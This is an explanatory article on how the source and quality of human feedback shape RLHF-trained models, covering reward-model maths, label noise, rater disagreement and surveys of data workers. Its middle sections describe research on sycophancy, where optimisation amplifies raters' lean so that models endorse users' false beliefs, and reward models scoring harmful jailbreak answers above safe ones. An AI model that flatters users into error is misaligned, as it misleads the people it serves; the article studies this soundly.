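# How the source and quality of human feedback shape what a trained model learns

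## How human judgements get into a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour from text that people wrote for other purposes, from example answers that people prepare for training, and from people's judgements of a model's answers. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

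The people who supply this material make mistakes, hold different values and follow someone else's instructions. How much this affects the finished model depends on the steps in between, which a single example can illustrate.

### One prompt through the whole process

Most later training procedures descend from the one OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Suppose the training prompts include one of the paper's examples, a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed.

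Before people judge a model's answers, the model goes through pretraining. A developer gathers an enormous body of text, largely from the internet, and adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the word (or fragment of a word) that came next in the text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. GPT-3, the pretrained model OpenAI started from, continued the pumpkin question with the claim that pumpkins are strong magnets and would pull the cannonball in. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives a milder example. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages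 behind it, named Bush, gave the dates of the presidency and stopped.

The next stage uses demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them for about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others typed by OpenAI's customers into an earlier version of the model. A contractor given the pumpkin question might write that the pumpkin would burst. As in pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next word, but the words now come from the demonstrations. The resulting model is called the base policy. A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and this one is the base because the later stages start from it.

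Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Lambert treats this as a core reason why training on comparisons works. The base policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who compares or scores answers for training) ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Records of these choices are called preference data. If answer A states that the pumpkin would almost certainly explode, and answer B that there are too many factors to tell, training keeps only which one the rater preferred, so the record would look the same even if both were wrong.

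A reward model then turns the choices into scores. OpenAI took a 6-billion-parameter version of the demonstration-trained model, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number for any prompt and answer. What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and about 95% for a difference of 3. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

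The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked B and the model scores B higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores B lower by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong. After many thousands of pairs, the model settles on the scores that best predict the raters' choices.

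The formula is an assumption about how people choose, borrowed from matching players in games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it is unclear whether the formula suits reward modeling, since raters make only sparse comparisons among a small number of answers.

Raters take no part in the last stage. The policy answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the base policy:

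$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average reward for its answers $y$ to prompts $x$, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

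The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely under the base policy and their rewards differ by 1, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimised policy picks the better of the two 73% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. With $\beta = 0.5$ the rate is 88%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives an answer that raters preferred about three times in four. The base policy also matters. If it made the worse answer a hundred times more likely than the better one, the optimised policy with $\beta = 1$ would still pick the better one less than 3% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the direction of both effects holds.

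In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues rearrange that solution to express the reward through the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy. They then put this ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward. Training directly on the preference data raises the ratio for preferred answers and lowers it for rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty still applies because the base policy is part of the loss.

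Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, however, the finished model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed factors such as the cannonball's density before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that the model hedges because this instruction led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model learned that preference, but they did not test the explanation.

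### What "source" and "quality" can mean

The phrase "high-quality human data" covers several things, and who does the judging is only one of them. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as fitted to a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia. They say it also reflects the researchers, who wrote the instructions, and OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. To see how much the individual raters mattered, they split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the left-out group. The gap is small, but all five groups were hired and briefed in the same way, so it is weak evidence about raters from elsewhere.

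What raters are shown and told to do also shapes the data. InstructGPT's raters saw each prompt without the setting it came from and had to guess what the customer wanted. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model family has its own patterns. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could follow both instructions correctly and choose differently between the same two answers.

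The feedback also depends on how carefully raters work and how their answers are combined. OpenAI screened its contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and generally told them to skip tasks beyond their expertise, though some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. To save money, most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so the data could not show any difference of opinion on those pairs. Lambert notes that some other early projects collected judgements on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a plain win or loss before training.

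A rater's diligence and the quality of the instructions vary independently. A diligent rater who follows a poor instruction produces consistent but misleading data, which would pass a consistency check.

### Random error, systematic bias and disagreement

Random error consists of mistakes that favour no particular kind of answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much rating data does not record real preferences. They found an example of random error in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A greeting gives a rater little to judge, and the scores show no consistent preference.

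Systematic bias is a tendency to favour some feature of an answer, such as length or agreement with the user, regardless of the answer's quality. The suspected preference for hedging among InstructGPT's raters is an example. More raters given the same instruction would have measured this bias more precisely but would not have cancelled it out.

Raters may judge the same answers differently because of error, different readings of the task or different values. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater may be perfectly consistent. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure alone does not show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from principle. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot separate the two either, because it has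 one reward per answer and no term for the rater. If A wins 73% of comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is about 1, whether every rater chooses A 73% of the time or 73% of raters always choose A and the rest never do.

Random error and bias can also be hard to separate in real data. In PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points out of 100 lower than more consistent ones. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers interpret this as inconsistency that leans permissive. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who discards "noisy" raters from such data also shifts the ratings toward greater harm.

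### Human preference data in 2026

Most of the InstructGPT recipe is now outdated. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* is a 2026 conversation between Lambert and Timbers, who had worked together on training recipes at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert says that published recipes use few human demonstrations and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Automatically checkable rewards have taken much of their place. For instance, a program can test whether a mathematical answer is correct without a human rater. Lambert expects that some human preference data is still in use but guesses that synthetic data plays a much bigger role. This includes AI feedback, where a model judges answers in place of a person, often guided by written principles. DPO has also faded from the leading recipes. However, Nvidia's Nemotron 3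 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and gained a good deal from it, and Timbers suspects that fashion drove some of the changes more than rigorous comparison did.

Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and mentions crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Human judgement probably matters most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, harm, or what a user would find helpful. Raters are also most likely to disagree on these questions.

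### Kinds of evidence

This secrecy is one reason the effect of human feedback on a model is hard to establish. Mathematical results hold only to the extent that raters behave as the results assume. Surveys of raters and audits of their data can reveal an error or a slant, but not whether any model learned it. Researchers can isolate a cause by training two models that differ only in their feedback, but they usually use smaller models and simpler recipes than those in commercial use. Released systems are the ones that matter, but their developers change many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of feedback. Studies of human teachers and of children suggest mechanisms to look for, but in learners built very differently from these models. A causal claim is reliable when a controlled experiment supports it and the same pattern appears in real preference data and in released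 models.

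## What the mathematics says about error, bias and disagreement

How disagreement among raters affects a model depends on its cause, and the formulas for the reward model and the optimised policy are enough to work out the main cases. A developer can mostly offset random error by buying more labels. More labels do not reduce systematic bias, however, and optimisation increases it. When raters want different things, training combines their preferences by a voting rule that the developer may never have chosen.

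### Random error

Suppose that 80% of careful judgements would favour answer A over answer B, and that inattention reverses a share $e$ of all labels, whichever answer they favour. A recorded vote for A is then either a real vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped. If $p$ is the true preference for A, the recorded preference is

$$p_{\text{seen}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{seen}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

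A's lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the lead keeps its sign and the order of the two answers stays the same, but the smaller lead is harder to detect. With $n$ labels, the recorded share on an evenly split pair typically differs from 50% by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so a lead that is five times smaller takes 25 times as many labels to stand out as clearly.

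| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for A | Fitted reward gap | Labels for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 11 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 31 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 278 |

The reward gap shrinks too. If A and B are equally likely under the base policy and $\beta = 1$, a policy trained on labels with 40% flipped picks A 56% of the time instead of 80%. A developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$, but only roughly, because flips compress strong preferences more than weak ones. If 99% of judgements favour A, flipping 40% of the labels reduces that share to 60%. The true reward gap for this pair is 3.3 times that of the 80% pair, but the fitted gap is only about 1.6 times as large. Noisy labels therefore preserve the order of the answers but understate how much worse a disastrous answer is than a slightly worse one.

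A developer who knows $e$ can undo the compression. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual DPO loss $L$ with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - e\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.4$, the corrected loss is three times the loss on the recorded label minus twice the loss on its opposite. If the policy favours the truly better answer by one unit of reward, the ordinary loss is 0.31 on a correct label and 1.31 on a flipped one. The corrected loss is −1.69 on a correct label and 3.31 on a flipped one. Correct labels make up 60% of the data and flipped labels 40%, so the average corrected loss is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

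Even with the correction, noisy labels increase the amount of data needed, because the individual values are now much further apart and it takes more of them to get a reliable average. For a simplified class of policies, and provided the base policy's answers cover the relevant range, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the method needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as DPO on clean data, which is again 25 times at $e = 0.4$. They also tested it on GPT-2 Large, a small model even by 2024 standards, which they trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels.

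In that test the researchers knew the error rate because they had flipped the labels themselves. The proof also assumes that the rate is known. For real data, they suggest choosing $e$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on data held back from training. Win rates alone are not enough to determine $e$, because a recorded preference of 56% fits a true 80% with 40% of labels flipped, a true 60% with 20% flipped, or a true 56% with no errors. Repeated judgements of the same comparison help more. If InstructGPT's raters had all shared the same true preferences and disagreed only because of independent flips, their 73% agreement rate would imply a flip rate of about 16%. The developer would then need roughly twice as many labels as with perfect raters, which would be manageable. But this calculation treats all disagreement as carelessness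 and does not detect errors that raters make together.

### Systematic bias

Errors that raters share behave quite differently from independent ones. The most detailed analysis concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) splits the problem into what optimisation does with a given reward and how raters' choices shape that reward.

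For the optimisation step, let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation, so that a larger $s$ means a weaker pull towards the base policy. In this notation the optimised policy weights each answer by $e^{sr}$, and the change in how often the behaviour occurs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{sr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{sr}\right]}$$

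The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. It becomes more common exactly when, among the base policy's answers, those that show it tend to have a higher $e^{sr}$. When optimisation is weak, comparing average rewards is enough, so agreement with a false belief grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This is true whatever the reason for the higher reward, so agreement grows even if those answers score well for their warmth rather than for agreeing.

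The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correction. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, doesn't directly show which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, and average the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing one. If there are enough choices and they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

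Optimisation can turn a modest lean among raters into the model's normal behaviour. Suppose that for every pair in which only one answer agrees with the user's mistake, raters pick that answer 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, so agreeing answers earn a reward higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the base policy agrees with the mistake 30% of the time. Optimisation at strength $s = 1/\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^s$. At strength 1 the rate rises to 39%. At strength 5 ($\beta = 0.2$) the odds go from 0.43 to 3.25 and the rate rises to about 76%, and at strength 10 it reaches 96%.

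Adding random error to the example dampens the effect. If 20% of labels also flip, the 60% preference appears as 56%, and strength 5 raises agreement with the mistake to 59% instead of 76%. However, the same noise also weakens every real preference for accuracy, so it is not a useful protection. A knowledgeable base policy protects better. If it agrees with the mistake only 1% of the time before training, it ends at about 7% with the same raters and strength, without the flipped labels.

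Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average reward is 0.09 below that of the corrections, because a heavy defeat counts for much more in log-odds than a narrow win. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity. But in this example agreement falls only while optimisation is extremely weak. Once the strength passes about 0.1, the policy drops the fawning answers and keeps the mildly agreeable ones. At strength 5 the agreement rate is about 75%, almost the same as without the fawning answers.

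The fitted reward can also favour a different kind of answer than the raters do when no set of rewards reproduces their choices. The paper includes a four-answer example in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. The reward can be relied on to favour the same side as the raters only if their tilt is large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

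The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise ("I think the answer is Yes"), and conversations in which the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar across three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Because the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, an average over all prompts would have hidden the problem.

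They then tested whether the lean predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N acts like stronger optimisation. With N = 16, an answer that outscores 90% of the model's output becomes about three times as likely as it was without selection, while a middling one is almost never chosen. On prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, sycophancy rose with N, and on the others it fell. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the test also showed that a lean measured on answers written to instructions carried over to answers that a different model gave without such instructions. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point. The study did not measure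 the raters themselves, so the link from their choices to the reward rests on the proofs and on audits of preference data that find raters tend to favour agreement.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{sr}$ over the base policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its corrections, the penalty is

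$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example this comes to $\ln 1.5$ at every strength, which cancels the raters' tilt and returns agreement to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF of all those that agree no more often than the base policy, so it keeps as much as possible of what the raters taught. It stops sycophancy from growing but does not reduce the 30% already present in the base policy.

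The penalty also needs a detector that can identify, during training, when the user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake. An answer may endorse a view by omission, and a policy being optimised will exploit whatever the detector misses. The researchers did not test the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal lowered sycophancy under best-of-N. They also concede that their two sets of answers may have differed in style. The agreeing answers may have sounded warmer or more assured, and they did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured preference for agreeing answers could be a preference for their tone.

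They also conjecture, again without testing it, that models will be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers than when independent raters judge them. Raters may favour agreement out of politeness or because they share the user's misconception, and they are most likely to share it when they wrote the prompt themselves.

### Disagreement

In the sycophancy example, all raters leaned the same way. When raters lean in different directions, fitting a single reward to their choices works like a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or their mood that day. They prove that the reward model averages over hidden context by the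 Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry formula fits data. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, then at the best fit each answer's total of predicted wins matches its total of observed wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

The right-hand side rises with $r_a$, so an answer that wins more often on average must receive a higher reward. The equation does not require the rewards to match the preference within each individual pair.

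Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and no one makes mistakes.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average win rate and so the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. Solving the equations gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the base policy gives the three answers equally often, the policy optimised at strength 5 gives B about 82% of the time.

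This need not be a bad outcome. A committee might well settle on B, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. But the result depends on details that nobody chose for their effect on it. B leads only because every rater prefers it to C, which is no one's favourite. If C appears less than half as often as each of the other two, A takes the lead. The answers that raters see normally come from the model in training, so how often it produces each answer helps to decide whose preferences prevail. Raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to rank B last, A would win with an average of 60%, against 50% for C and 40% for B.

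A ranking also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on paying for college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the advice mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant then gains 3.2 points per user on average, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so training removes the mention.

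Hidden context does no such damage if its effects on the value of each answer are independent and follow the same distribution. The rewards then rank answers by average benefit, and disagreement acts like random error. The damage comes from answers that matter far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method given only the winner of each comparison can recover average benefit in every case, however many comparisons it has.

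#### Reward models that keep a spread

Their reply is to have the reward model output a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. In one version every answer gets a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model learns both by predicting

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks an answer whose value depends on something missing from the data, and unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it does not vanish as labels accumulate.

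They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, hiding from the reward model which instruction each rater had followed. A measure of how much of the variation in value the visible text explains was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the conflict without using the raters' instructions. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into breaking its rules. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13% in the better version of the method, while accuracy at predicting which answers raters found more helpful fell from 68% to 66%. These results are for reward models only, and the researchers did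 not train a chatbot with them.

Pessimism works well when the concern is harm, because one group's strong objection is a good reason to hold back. But it would not help the low-income students. The range for advice about the grant is wide because a minority values it so highly, and a rule based on the low end of that range would still drop the advice. Detecting disagreement therefore does not settle how to respond to it.

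Raters may also find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice conceals. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted each of at least two answers, so any method that keeps a single winner would discard an answer that most judges found acceptable. The researchers interpret this as a sign of distinct cultural and historical viewpoints, but the 79% figure can't establish that. If participants had accepted answers at random at their overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written justifications are better evidence for the cultural reading.

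#### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best achievable outcome. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half of it.

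In their model each person follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula, choosing A over B with probability $\sigma(k(u_A - u_B))$. The constant $k$ measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

even with unlimited people. If someone facing their most and least favourite answers picks the wrong one 1% of the time, $k$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

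A simple example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 81% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. With $k = 4.6$, the first group nearly always chooses the special answer, while the second group chooses against it only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, every possible pair splits 50 to 50. The data therefore can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other answer is 0.08, a ratio of about 2.3.

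Oddly, the formula also implies that the bound gets worse as people choose more reliably. People waver more between answers they value almost equally, so their inconsistency indicates how strong a preference is. A perfectly consistent rater votes the same way whether the preference is trivial or vital. Random label flips don't carry this information, because they are equally likely on close and lopsided pairs. A developer who cleans data until every rater is perfectly consistent might therefore lose information about how strong the preferences are.

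Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, standard RLHF has a worst case at this value of $k$ that is above 2.34 and at most 2.34 squared, about 5.5. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially in $k$. The same results hold for DPO. The exponential case requires raters to compare a very different mix of answers from the one the base policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two mixes match, as they roughly did for InstructGPT. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the best possible bound. It drops the reward model and looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the three-answer election, it would choose A, which wins 60% against either opponent.

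Nash learning still gives everyone the same policy, which leaves open how well it serves particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the same bound can hold for every group in a list of overlapping groups at once, if the model may answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. Where nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a simulation of one comparison per person, based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both numbers are far below the theoretical worst case, which suggests that ordinary preferences produce less distortion than populations constructed to make a method fail. The improvement depends on knowing something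 about users that is related to their preferences. If the groups are unrelated to preferences, the earlier limit still applies.

### When the assumed rater is wrong

Each of these calculations assumes a formula for how people choose. Real people will depart from any formula, so it matters whether a small departure causes only a small error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined this for rewards inferred from people's actions in control tasks. Their data are demonstrations rather than comparisons, but both kinds of inference assume how behaviour depends on reward and then find the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely.

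Their discouraging first result applies when actions vary continuously. For any dataset and any margin, however small, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within that margin of the assumed model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction is contrived, because it changes the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset and almost nowhere else.

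Real biases are usually smoother than that. If the probability of each action varies regularly enough with the reward parameters (technically, if it is strongly log-concave in them), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the assumed and the actual human, so a more accurate model of the human lowers this limit proportionally. Hong and colleagues found that reward error did fall as the human model improved, both in simulated grid worlds and in a lunar-landing game with real human players. The regularity condition can fail even in simple cases, and they give an example.

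The type of irrationality in human feedback seems to matter more than its exact degree. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference went badly wrong when it treated short-sighted people as noisy. Assuming the right type of irrationality but the wrong degree was in many cases still much better than assuming noise. The corresponding mistake with preference data would be to treat a shared taste for agreement as random error. If raters chose agreement 60% of the time, the corrected loss for flipped labels would treat that as a noisy sign of an even stronger preference for agreement, and would strengthen the bias.

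Limiting the error in the reward also does not limit the error in behaviour. In the sycophancy example, at strength 5, agreement would have fallen from 30% to about 5% if raters had picked the correction in 60% of mixed pairs, and risen to 76% if they had picked the agreeing answer in 60%. The rewards in the two cases differ by only 0.81.

All of these results assume that raters' choice probabilities are fixed, so raters do not tire, learn the developer's tastes or change their standards as the model improves. The results also assume that training finds the exact best fit to its data. Most of the analyses of preference data also assume that the model can learn the right answer to each prompt independently, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts. This sharing could help by averaging out random errors that would overwhelm the signal in any single comparison. It could also spread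 a tendency to agree with users from opinion questions, where it does little harm, to medical ones. The equations do not determine which effect is larger.

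## Surveys and reports on the people who give feedback

The fixed probabilities in these formulas represent the judgments of people who follow an instruction guide, earn an hourly wage and are often timed. The client can change any of these conditions. AI developers publish little about them, so most public knowledge comes from surveys and journalism.

### From 40 contractors to more than 10,000

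OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues selected them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers asked about cultural groups because they could not legally hire by demographic group.

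A screening test removes careless raters, but it also removes people who disagree with the researchers for good reasons. The test did not noticeably increase agreement among raters. The screened group agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group from the same suppliers who had not taken the test. The difference may come from the answers each group happened to compare.

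The workforce is now far larger. The 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. General crowd workers take short tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or work for outsourcing firms. A Guardian investigation, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), found thousands of people rating answers for Google in subjects from medicine to astrophysics.

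Specialists come through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that applicants usually enter through a video interview with an AI avatar, and Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2% of them. Ordinary users also give feedback when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. They have no training or instructions, and they judge answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy.

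Developers also change suppliers. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale AI. A developer that switches suppliers replaces many of its raters at once, so a shift in its preference data may reflect the new workforce rather than a change in what people want.

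### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, reports on the working conditions of US data workers. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with TechEquity, a campaign group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, and their median pay was $15 an hour. Their jobs ranged from rating search results to training chatbots, so not all of them supplied preference data.

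Of the 69% who had to meet an average time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A Telus worker said that time beyond the limit went unpaid. At the median wage, a five-minute task earns $1.25, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it makes $7.50 an hour. Under such a rule, raters earn more per hour if they judge by length, layout and confident tone, which they can see at a glance, than if they check whether claims are true. Haste could therefore cause systematic bias as well as random error, but the survey did not measure the quality of the ratings.

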